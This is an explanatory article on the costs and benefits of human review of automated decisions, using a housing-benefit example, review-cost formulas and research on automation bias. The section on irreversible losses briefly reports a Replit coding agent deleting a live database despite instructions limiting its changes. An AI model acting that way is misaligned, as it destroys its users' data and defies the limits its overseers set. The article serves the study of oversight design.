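# The costs of human control over automated decisions

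## What human control of automated decisions means

Human control of automated decisions means giving a person the power to approve, change or stop what a computer system decides. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks to approve credit, employers to sift job applicants and hospitals to read scans. Some systems learn patterns from past cases (machine learning), while others apply fixed rules that officials wrote. Laws, ethics codes and company policies often require human control, on the expectation that a person will catch the system's errors. But people also miss errors, add new ones and take time, and the extent of these drawbacks depends a good deal on the person's role.

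### One benefit claim, four arrangements

Suppose a man who works irregular shifts applies for a housing benefit. The agency's software finds a mismatch between his declared income and his employer's records, and wrongly calculates that he earns too much to qualify because it treats one busy month as typical. What happens to him next depends on where in the process the agency has put its staff.

A caseworker may decide a claim herself after reading the software's recommendation and the claimant's payslips. An agency with more claims may let the software draft each decision and letter, which go out once the caseworker approves them. A busier agency may let the software send the letters itself while a supervisor monitors the decisions and can halt or reverse any of them. Officials may also just choose the rules and read the monthly totals, so that no one looks at an individual case unless the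 claimant appeals. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example of this last arrangement in which a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and no one reviews the case unless the customer challenges the decision.

Human review means that a person, the reviewer, checks an automated decision before or after it takes effect and can change it. An override occurs when the reviewer replaces the machine's decision with a different one. Software that only gives advice is also relevant, because advising and deciding are hard to separate in practice. Police in Durham, England, introduced software in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating, according to *Human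 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

Specialists classify human control by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts people in the loop if they approve each decision, on the loop if they monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and over the loop if they set objectives and check aggregate results. Approving each decision gives people the most control but is the slowest, and reviewers with too many decisions start approving them without scrutiny. Monitoring keeps the machine's speed but relies on people staying alert, and their attention fades. People who check only aggregate results learn late about harm to an individual.

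Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on it more sharply, by what the process does by default. By this definition, a caseworker who goes home early was in the loop if claims pile up undecided, and on the loop, in a corrective role, if the letters keep going out. A supervisor who watches and deliberately leaves a decision alone still contributes something on this account, since she would have stopped a defective one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) separates supervisors who watch in real time from those who check logs periodically. If supervisors only check logs, the man receives his refusal before any correction.

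Systems also differ in how much the reviewer can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the person as an "oracle", a term from computability theory for an outside source that a program can consult, and count the consultations whose answers can alter the result. If there are none, the person can only let the process finish or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring. If there is one, at the end, the person picks the outcome. If there are many, the person and the machine work the problem out together. A caseworker who can only release or block a drafted refusal is therefore doing trivial monitoring, even though no refusal goes out without her approval. She would have more influence if she could choose between a refusal, a partial award and a full one, and more again if the software asked her questions along the way, such as whether last month's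 overtime was unusual. Chiodo and colleagues think this last arrangement has the greatest potential for safety, but a tired caseworker may still answer the questions carelessly.

### Meaningful human control

A person can occupy any of these positions and still control very little. Control that is more than nominal is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to a 2001 article on future warfare. Such control became a political demand with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The UK government had promised that weapons would always stay under human control, but a Ministry of Defence document described letting an aircraft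 fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and possibly a small legal one. To give the promise some content, Article 36 argued that operators should have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, that a person should take a positive action to start each attack, and that those responsible should answer for the outcome.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) explained why it used the word "meaningful". The group argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, does not control the weapon in any substantial sense. It deliberately left governments to negotiate how much more a person must do.

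*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied the philosophical definition that much later work builds on. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone outside needs help but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person, who acts on someone else's reasons, fails the second. The paper treats the machine as part of the process through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

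Tracking requires the decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition therefore concerns what a system would do if the facts were different, and a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of that. The agency's reason for refusing a claimant is that he has enough money. Software that reacts to mismatched records is responding to something that often accompanies having enough money, and it fails on the shift worker much as the classifier fails on the husky.

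Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design, deploy or operate the system, who can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This person need not be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The condition fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can happen in a benefits agency. The supplier's engineers know that the software handles irregular earnings badly but assume that caseworkers will make up for it, while the caseworkers who sign the letters assume that the engineers have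 dealt with it. If harm follows, no one can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Together, the conditions describe control in which a system responds to relevant human reasons, and in which one can trace its behaviour to a person who understands it and can answer for it. Having a person approve every case is not enough to meet these conditions. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, it is not always necessary either, since the relevant reasons may be those of lawmakers or designers. A system can be under meaningful control and still be bad. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack for that reason, has meaningful control over it.

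Writers who accept the phrase still disagree about which human, which control and what makes it meaningful. A designer can satisfy the tracing condition, but the ICO does not count building the system or doing spot checks as meaningful involvement. It requires somebody with training and authority to consider each person's case before the decision applies. They differ partly because the ICO wants to know when a legal safeguard applies, while the philosophers want to know who can bear responsibility. What humans are meant to control has also shifted. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the end of Article 36's phrase, "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over each attack, the weapon as a whole or only its critical functions.

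The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of decisions. A caseworker who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it, but does not improve its decisions, could pass the tracing test without meeting this standard. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the reasons a system is meant to track do not always favour one option, as may happen when two job applicants have different strengths. It is then unclear what the system should do. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the term "meaningful human control", arguing that it makes little sense to build autonomous systems and then limit their autonomy to satisfy a control requirement. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that no definition is universally accepted.

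### Reasons for a human, and costs

McCoy and colleagues sort the common reasons for keeping a person involved into three classes: performance, responsibility and moral judgement. The performance argument is that people catch errors. Systems that learned from typical cases can do badly on unusual ones. The Australian government's automated debt calculation, known as robo-debt, often overestimated the debts of people with very uneven incomes, whom its designers had not considered. A human check may be useful even where the machine rarely fails, because machine errors can differ in kind from human ones and occasionally be catastrophic. Airlines keep pilots to oversee the autopilot for this reason, although pilots are themselves a frequent cause of accidents.

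Others want a person to be answerable for the outcome. When a robot injures a bystander, the manufacturer, the programmer and the user could all be liable, and McCoy and colleagues point to a gap in American law for cases where an autonomous system does harm that no one intended or could foresee. There are also moral arguments for human control. Many people want a human judge to decide on bail or a sentence because such decisions call for empathy and a feeling for context, despite some evidence that algorithms predict reoffending at least as well as experts do. The Holy See has taken a stricter view on weapons, arguing that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control life and death, however advanced the machine. Some writers make a related objection based on human dignity.

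Only the performance argument depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Organisations seldom say which argument they have in mind, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not make it clear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds three origins for the phrase: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises serious actions; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data. An agency that appoints a caseworker to authorise refusals may not have given her the time or the payslips she needs to find the wrong ones.

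Reviewers miss some of the machine's errors. The detection rate is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers notice and correct. The shift worker benefits from review only if they notice and correct his wrongful refusal. Reviewers also change some correct decisions to wrong ones, for example by paying a claimant whom the software had correctly refused. The wrongful override rate is the share of the machine's correct decisions that they change in this way.

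Review also takes time and money. McCoy and colleagues note that someone has to build the monitoring apparatus, and that the automated routine may have to pause while a person decides. For trivial decisions, such as those that networking equipment makes constantly, review is plainly not worth it. In tightly linked systems, human control over one decision can also cause problems elsewhere. If self-driving cars cross a junction at speed by predicting one another's movements, a single car whose passenger might suddenly override it makes all the others less safe.

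It can also become unclear who is responsible when the agency points to the caseworker and the caseworker points to the software. The EDPS warns against adding a human to deflect accountability. In its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), it asks for oversight in proportion to the risk and advises organisations not to use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

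Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It lowers the detection rate, as when a caseworker signs the shift worker's refusal without opening his payslips. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it is more accurate. It raises the wrongful override rate, because the caseworker overturns sound refusals along with bad ones. Warning staff against trusting the software too much may lead them to catch more bad refusals but also to overturn more sound ones.

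## How to calculate whether a human review is worth its cost

Human review is worth its cost when the losses it prevents exceed the losses and expenses it adds. For the benefits agency, the calculation uses six quantities. The error rate, q, is the share of claims that the software decides wrongly. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and the wrongful override rate, f, is the share of correct decisions that they change to wrong ones. L is the loss from an uncorrected error, such as the refusal of the shift worker's claim, and M is the loss from a wrongful override. The cost of one review, k, includes the reviewer's time and any harm from making the claimant wait.

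### The review inequality

Take a single claim that the software has just decided. The decision is wrong with probability q, and the reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability d, so review saves q·d·L on average. The decision is right with probability 1 − q, and the reviewer spoils a right decision with probability f, so review also costs (1 − q)·f·M. The agency pays k either way. Review therefore pays when

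q·d·L > (1 − q)·f·M + k

Errors that reviewers miss appear on neither side, because they do the same harm with or without review.

Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims, the software gets 2% of them wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. A wrong decision costs $1,000, whether the software or a reviewer makes it, and a review costs $5. Reviewers then correct 100 of the 200 errors, which saves $100,000. If they also change 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 294 errors, which cost $294,000. The reviews themselves cost $50,000, so the agency ends up $244,000 worse off than it would be without review. If reviewers change only 0.5% of the correct decisions, the agency comes out $1,000 ahead.

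| Machine error rate | Wrongful override rate | Saved by correcting errors | Lost by spoiling correct decisions | Cost of reviewing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | $100,000 | $294,000 | $50,000 | −$244,000 |
| 2% | 0.5% | $100,000 | $49,000 | $50,000 | +$1,000 |
| 10% | 3% | $500,000 | $270,000 | $50,000 | +$180,000 |

The wrongful override rate matters so much because the software makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. Reviewers who fix half of the wrong decisions can still add more errors than they remove if they override even a small percentage of the correct ones.

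Such calculations are older than machine learning. In 1986 the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule for incoming factory parts, reproduced on Michel Baudin's blog (2017). A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise, it should inspect none. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared people and automation as fault detectors, using their rates of misses and false alarms, the costs of each outcome and how often faults occur. Mateos-Garcia (2017), in *To Err is Algorithm*, applied similar reasoning to algorithms and their supervisors. In the essay version, Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), supervision makes sense when the chance of an error, times the chance that a supervisor catches it,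 times the gain from fixing it, exceeds the cost of supervising. The essay acknowledges that this leaves out the supervisor's own mistakes.

The omission changes the answer. Solving the review inequality for q gives the break-even error rate, the machine error rate below which review costs more than it saves:

(f·M + k) / (d·L + f·M)

For a perfect reviewer, who catches every error without spoiling any correct decisions, this reduces to Deming's rule, and the agency's break-even rate is 0.5%. For reviewers who catch half of the errors and spoil 3% of correct decisions, the rate rises to 6.6%. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, its error rate falls between the two, so an agency that followed Deming's rule would review every claim and lose money with these reviewers.

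### Better machines and higher stakes

In the last row of the table, the same reviewers produce a gain of $180,000 when the software is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the supplier reduces the software's error rate to 2% and the reviewers work exactly as before. Each percentage point of improvement removes 100 errors, of which reviewers would have caught 50, so review saves $50,000 less. It also gives reviewers 100 more correct decisions, and they wrongly change three of them, which costs another $3,000. Eight points of improvement therefore turn the gain of $180,000 into the loss of $244,000.

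The agency is still better off with the new software. Remaining errors, spoiled decisions and reviewing together cost it $444,000, down from $820,000. But if it used the new software without review, its costs would be only $200,000. A rule that made sense when the agency adopted it can therefore become harmful even if nobody changes the rule or does their job worse.

The argument that important decisions need a human check depends on the quality of the reviewer, because higher stakes do not necessarily make a review worth its cost. If L and M rise together, the $5 soon stops mattering, and review pays off only if q/(1 − q) exceeds f/d. For these reviewers, that means the software's error rate must be above about 5.7%. With the 2% software, review loses money at any stakes, and the loss grows as the stakes rise. If a wrong decision cost $100,000, the loss would be about $19.5 million.

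Whether review is worth its cost also depends on whether wrongful refusals and wrongful payments cost the same. A wrongly refused tenant may lose his home, while an agency may recover money it wrongly paid. If M stays at $1,000, reviewing refusals from the 2% software breaks even once a wrongful refusal costs $3,440. An agency should therefore do the calculation separately for refusals and approvals. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) similarly uses separate costs for false alarms and misses in environmental predictions, and includes the reviewer's own errors in the cost of review.

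### How long a reviewer should check

The calculation so far treats the detection rate as fixed, but a caseworker who reads a file for longer will find more defects. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should keep checking, with every loss measured in minutes. A worker receives a draft from an AI system that contains a defect with probability q, and checks it for V minutes. The time needed to find a defect varies randomly around an average of κ (kappa) minutes, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), which is 63% after κ minutes and 86% after twice as long. A defect that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair. One that the worker misses takes up c minutes later, often of someone else's time.

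Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. In the first minute, the worker finds a defect with a probability of roughly q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The first minute is therefore worth spending only if q·(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, which gives the break-even error rate for checking:

q† = κ/(c − R)

If the machine is wrong more often than this, the worker should start checking, but each further minute brings less, because a defect would probably have turned up already. After V minutes the return on another minute has shrunk to q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ. The worker should stop when that equals 1, which happens after

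V* = κ·ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find a defect and 10 to repair it, while an escaped defect takes 600 minutes to fix. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A worker should check for about 12 minutes if the machine's error rate is 10%, for about 4 minutes if it is 2%, and not at all if it is 0.5%.

At the best stopping time, a defect still has a chance of q†/q of going unnoticed, so the share of all drafts that go out defective is q times q†/q, or q†. Both the 10% machine and the 2% machine therefore lead to finished work with a defect rate of 0.85%. The better machine saves time, but the defect rate of finished work doesn't fall until the machine's error rate drops below the point where checking stops. The detection rate d falls from about 92% with the 10% machine to 58% with the 2% machine, even though reviewers are just as attentive. An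 agency that measures d on its old software and uses the same figure in the review inequality for the new software will overestimate what review catches.

The mathematics comes from the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) explains how to distribute search effort across the places where a target may be. Lijo's reviewer fits this theory as a special case with only one place to search.

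Lijo's worker never changes a correct draft to a wrong one. With the 2% machine, 4 minutes of checking lower the expected total loss per draft from 12 minutes to about 9.5. A reviewer who also spoiled 3% of the correct drafts, at a loss of 600 minutes each, would add more than 17 minutes per draft, more than the checking saves. The stopping rule is useful for a reviewer who rarely spoils correct drafts, which the review inequality has to establish first.

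The model also assumes that the worker cares about the full cost of an escaped defect. Suppose a caseworker expects to lose only 60 minutes of her own time to an error, because the claimant and the appeals office bear the rest. By the same formula, her own break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%, so she has no reason to check software that is wrong 9% of the time. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analysed this conflict in a model of workers who are neither biased nor lazy, and who choose both whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. They found that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can lead one worker to do the job by hand and another to delegate it. They also found that a better AI system lowers the quality of some workers' output, because it makes delegating more attractive to them than it is to their employer.

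### The price of trusting too much, and of stopping

Workers rarely know the machine's true error rate. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the machine is m times more reliable than it is loses κ·(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided the true error rate is high enough that she still checks a little. In his example, a worker who overestimates reliability tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but ends up losing 33.5 (6.7κ) once the extra defects come back. A worker who thinks the machine is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes (1.4κ) to unnecessary checking.

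Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of suspicion. That advice is less safe than it looks, because his model includes only the time that suspicion takes. A suspicious caseworker may also overturn sound refusals. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and spoiling a correct draft does as much harm as missing a faulty one, then raising the wrongful override rate by five percentage points would cancel the whole advantage of suspicion.

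Stopping review altogether requires evidence that the machine's error rate is below break-even. Lijo's rule gets this evidence from audits. If the true error rate were 0.85%, there would be a 5% chance of finding no defects in 352 drafts, so 352 clean audits in a row show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.85%. The number of clean audits needed is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate. The more an escaped error costs, the lower the break-even rate and the more audits the agency needs. At a break-even rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. The audited drafts must all come from the kind of task that the machine will do unchecked, so a supplier's test results on other material do not count.

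### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. One of Anthropic's Claude models checked briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. The figures came from filings too recent to be in Claude's training data, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

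When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more figures at higher rates, as the model predicts, but the increase was not gradual. In 96% of reviews it checked either no figures or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every figure in every review.

He then planted errors in 30% of the drafts and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. The false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. The reviewer corrected the planted figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so the loss came entirely from not looking. Instructing it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified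 made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the stated error rate unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo also had the reviewer check 20 drafts without planted errors. It looked up every figure and corrected nothing, because the drafts were all correct. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, about twice as many clean audits as the 4.5% threshold required. Drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer's model write the briefs by itself.

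It is unclear how far these results apply to caseworkers. The reviewer was a single model with the prices written into its instructions, and it seems to have done the arithmetic it was given. A caseworker rarely knows what an error costs and, unlike the model, gets tired. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an overstated accuracy figure can do harm purely by leading a reviewer to check less.

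### Rates that nobody has measured

Few organisations could fill in the review inequality for their own staff. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on human oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies using artificial checking tasks, so planners have to assume the rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates extra checks on claims for US food benefits. It assumes that a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. For a reviewer following up an AI system's warning, it assumes 5 minutes and an 80% chance. In the simulation, selecting cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI warnings, and the combined method's advantage held across a wide range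 of assumptions. However, the simulation counts only the time reviewers spend dismissing false warnings. If some reviewers act on those warnings and alter correct payments, the savings will be smaller.

An agency can measure the detection rate by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends for people who check software, though Lijo acknowledges that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The same paper suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing, but frequent overrides don't show that review is working. In the first example above, reviewers override the software 394 times, and only 100 of those overrides are right. To find the wrongful override rate, someone has to re-examine decisions that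 were correct before the reviewer saw them. Among 200 such decisions, a rate of 0.5% would produce one wrongly changed decision and a rate of 3% would produce six. In the example, the difference between those two rates decides whether review is worth its cost.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a shortcut that needs only the error rate remaining after review. Review is worth its cost if the machine's error rate exceeds that remaining rate plus the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. In the first example, reviewers miss errors in 1% of all claims and introduce errors in another 2.94%, which leaves 3.94% wrong. Dividing the $5 review cost by the $1,000 loss adds 0.5%, for a total of 4.44%. This is well above the software's 2%, so review isn't worth its cost. The agency can estimate the remaining rate by auditing a sample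 of final decisions, without working out who caused each mistake. It has to repeat the audit after every upgrade because the remaining rate depends on the software as well as the staff.

More accurate software may also leave errors that are harder to spot. In tests with face recognition, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that the share of false matches people caught fell by more than half when the system was at its strictest setting, where it made the fewest false matches. If the agency's detection rate fell from 50% to 25% as its software's error rate improved to 2%, review would prevent $50,000 of losses and cost $50,000 in staff time. The agency would then only break even, provided reviewers never changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

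The value of a review is hardest to measure when the reviewer's decision can keep anyone from learning whether the machine was right. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, management scientists at ESMT Berlin, studied supervisors who oversee a machine's high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* they argue that a supervisor who tries to make the best choice in each case may never find out whether the machine decides better than she does. Supervisors can therefore constantly override a machine because they lack evidence about it, not only because they distrust it.

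### Rare and irreversible losses

L is an average, so a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that one in every 200 errors costs the agency $1 million and the rest cost $1,000 each. The average loss per error rises to about $6,000, and the review that lost $244,000 now gains about $255,000. But this holds only if reviewers catch the disastrous errors as often as the others. If they always miss the disastrous ones, review still prevents only $1,000 losses. L should therefore be the average loss from the errors that reviewers catch.

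Some losses also jump at a threshold. Chohlas-Wood describes a US law under which, from October 2027, states must pay at least 5% of their food-benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Correcting a few more cases could save a state just above 6% hundreds of millions of dollars, while a state with a 4% error rate would save only the money it had mispaid in those cases.

If harm is irreversible, a correction counts only if it comes before the harm is done. A supervisor who reads logs only at the end of the day therefore has a detection rate of zero in the inequality, even if they notice every error. In July 2025 a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions limiting what it could change. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*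 and say that restricted permissions and separate test and live systems should come before supervision. It is often cheaper to remove the machine's ability to cause such losses than to pay someone to watch it.

An agency may reasonably pay more for human review than the review saves on average if it avoids a small chance of ruin, much as people do when they buy insurance. The agency should then say how much more it is willing to pay. Otherwise, the possibility of a catastrophe can be used to justify any amount of review, including review that would not prevent it.

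### Errors in clusters, and error rates that drift

The inequality assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. Suppose the software's average error rate is 2%, but after a faulty update it gets 12% of one week's 1,000 claims wrong, compared with 0.9% of the other 9,000. Reviewing all 10,000 claims still loses $244,000 at the 3% wrongful override rate. Reviewing only that week's claims corrects 60 errors, wrongly overrides about 26 correct decisions and gains roughly $29,000, but the agency would have to notice the problem during that week.

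With AI agents, one error can also cause the next. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then rely on the result. If each error causes half of another on average, a single mistake leads to two errors in total, including itself, so catching it at the start is worth twice as much as catching an isolated error. Yan and colleagues looked for clusters of errors in records of coding sessions and of agents carrying out multi-step tasks. In both, a statistical model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that did not. They call the analysis exploratory, and the labels on the coding errors are provisional.

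They then simulated a project that passes back and forth between a person and an AI agent. Each incident raises the risk of further incidents, but this effect fades over time. The person costs more but can check the agent's work, which makes one incident less likely to set off others. Each handover has a fee. A learning algorithm produced a policy for when to switch, which did better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout. In one simulated run, the policy moved more strongly towards a human takeover after incidents. During quiet periods, it reduced checking and moved towards returning control to the agent.

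The amount of human control varied widely with the settings. In runs that began with the agent in charge, people had control 46.4% of the time under the baseline settings. This fell to 0.9% when incidents were half as likely to set off others, and rose to 73.6% when they were one and a half times as likely. Cost mattered about as much. People's share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% as the fixed cost of human control rose from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it. Yan and colleagues assumed that checking reduces later incidents and that the supervisor sees each incident promptly, but real supervisors often don't see incidents promptly. An agency therefore can't use these percentages to decide how much supervision to buy. They do suggest that a fixed amount, chosen from the average error rate, will often be far from the best one.

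Error rates also change over longer periods. Mateos-Garcia expected algorithms to lose accuracy as organisations used them more, because they would meet more unusual cases and people would learn to game them. He also noted that some penalties come late, as when YouTube's advertisers discovered that their adverts had been running beside hate videos. For these reasons he recommended keeping human reviewers even where errors do little harm, since they can warn the organisation when accuracy drops.

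The concern is sound, but addressing it does not require a person to review every decision. A clean audit is evidence only about the software and claims in the period it covers, so *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes permission to automate depend on recent audits. The agency could let its software, which has a 2% error rate, decide alone and have experienced staff thoroughly examine 200 of the 10,000 claims. At $50 each, those audits would cost $10,000, a fifth of the cost of quickly reviewing every claim. They would find about 4 errors if the error rate were still 2%, and about 20 if it had risen back to 10%, the level at which reviewing every claim is worth the cost again.

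## Why reviewers miss machine errors

The reviewers in the worked example catch half of the software's errors. Real reviewers can catch far fewer, even when anyone who looked would recognise the errors.

A caseworker can miss a wrongful refusal because she cannot tell it from a sound one, or because she has doubts but wants stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures these two causes separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily they report an error, which depends on how much evidence they require (their criterion). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, and argue that the task, the system and the person can all affect both sensitivity and response bias.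 They also apply it to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs are errors.

Moving the criterion changes the detection rate and the wrongful override rate together. Suppose the caseworker gives each decision a mental score for how wrong it looks. The scores of correct decisions form a bell curve, and those of wrong decisions form an identical curve two standard deviations higher. If she objects to every score above the midpoint between the two curves, she catches 84% of errors but overturns 16% of correct decisions. If she objects only to scores more than one standard deviation above the midpoint, she catches 50% and overturns 2.3%. Among 10,000 claims with 200 errors, she would miss 68 more errors with the higher criterion but overturn about 1,330 fewer correct decisions. Reluctance to object is therefore often sensible where errors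 are rare. To catch more errors without overturning more correct decisions, she needs better sensitivity, which requires looking at the evidence and understanding it.

### Rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later replications with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage scans and road hazards.

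People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who catch half of all errors may therefore catch a much smaller share of an unusual type, such as the miscalculation of a shift worker's earnings.

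*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a very large standardised difference of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results. The effect was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Many reviewers never get such feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the effect on them.

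Inattention is another explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. On that account, people never take in the evidence, so their criterion for judging it makes no difference.

### Watching a reliable machine

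Engineers met the same problem in factories and cockpits long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, though people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

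Bainbridge also called checking a computer's decisions an impossible task, even for an attentive operator. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its results seem acceptable.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues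 are more hopeful about training that exposes people to actual system errors, which can help them recognise such errors later.

As in Lijo's model, Sterz and colleagues consider it rational to turn to other work when a system rarely fails. But a caseworker who does so may be unprepared when the software receives a new type of claim. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. This reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.

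### Errors that look right

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, one that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and remained so after seeing how the previous round had turned out. Those who found one tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more without typing. A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly. On the next task, they resolved 12 of 24 silent defects, but when one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest an agency should not expect one visible mistake to keep its reviewers alert for long.

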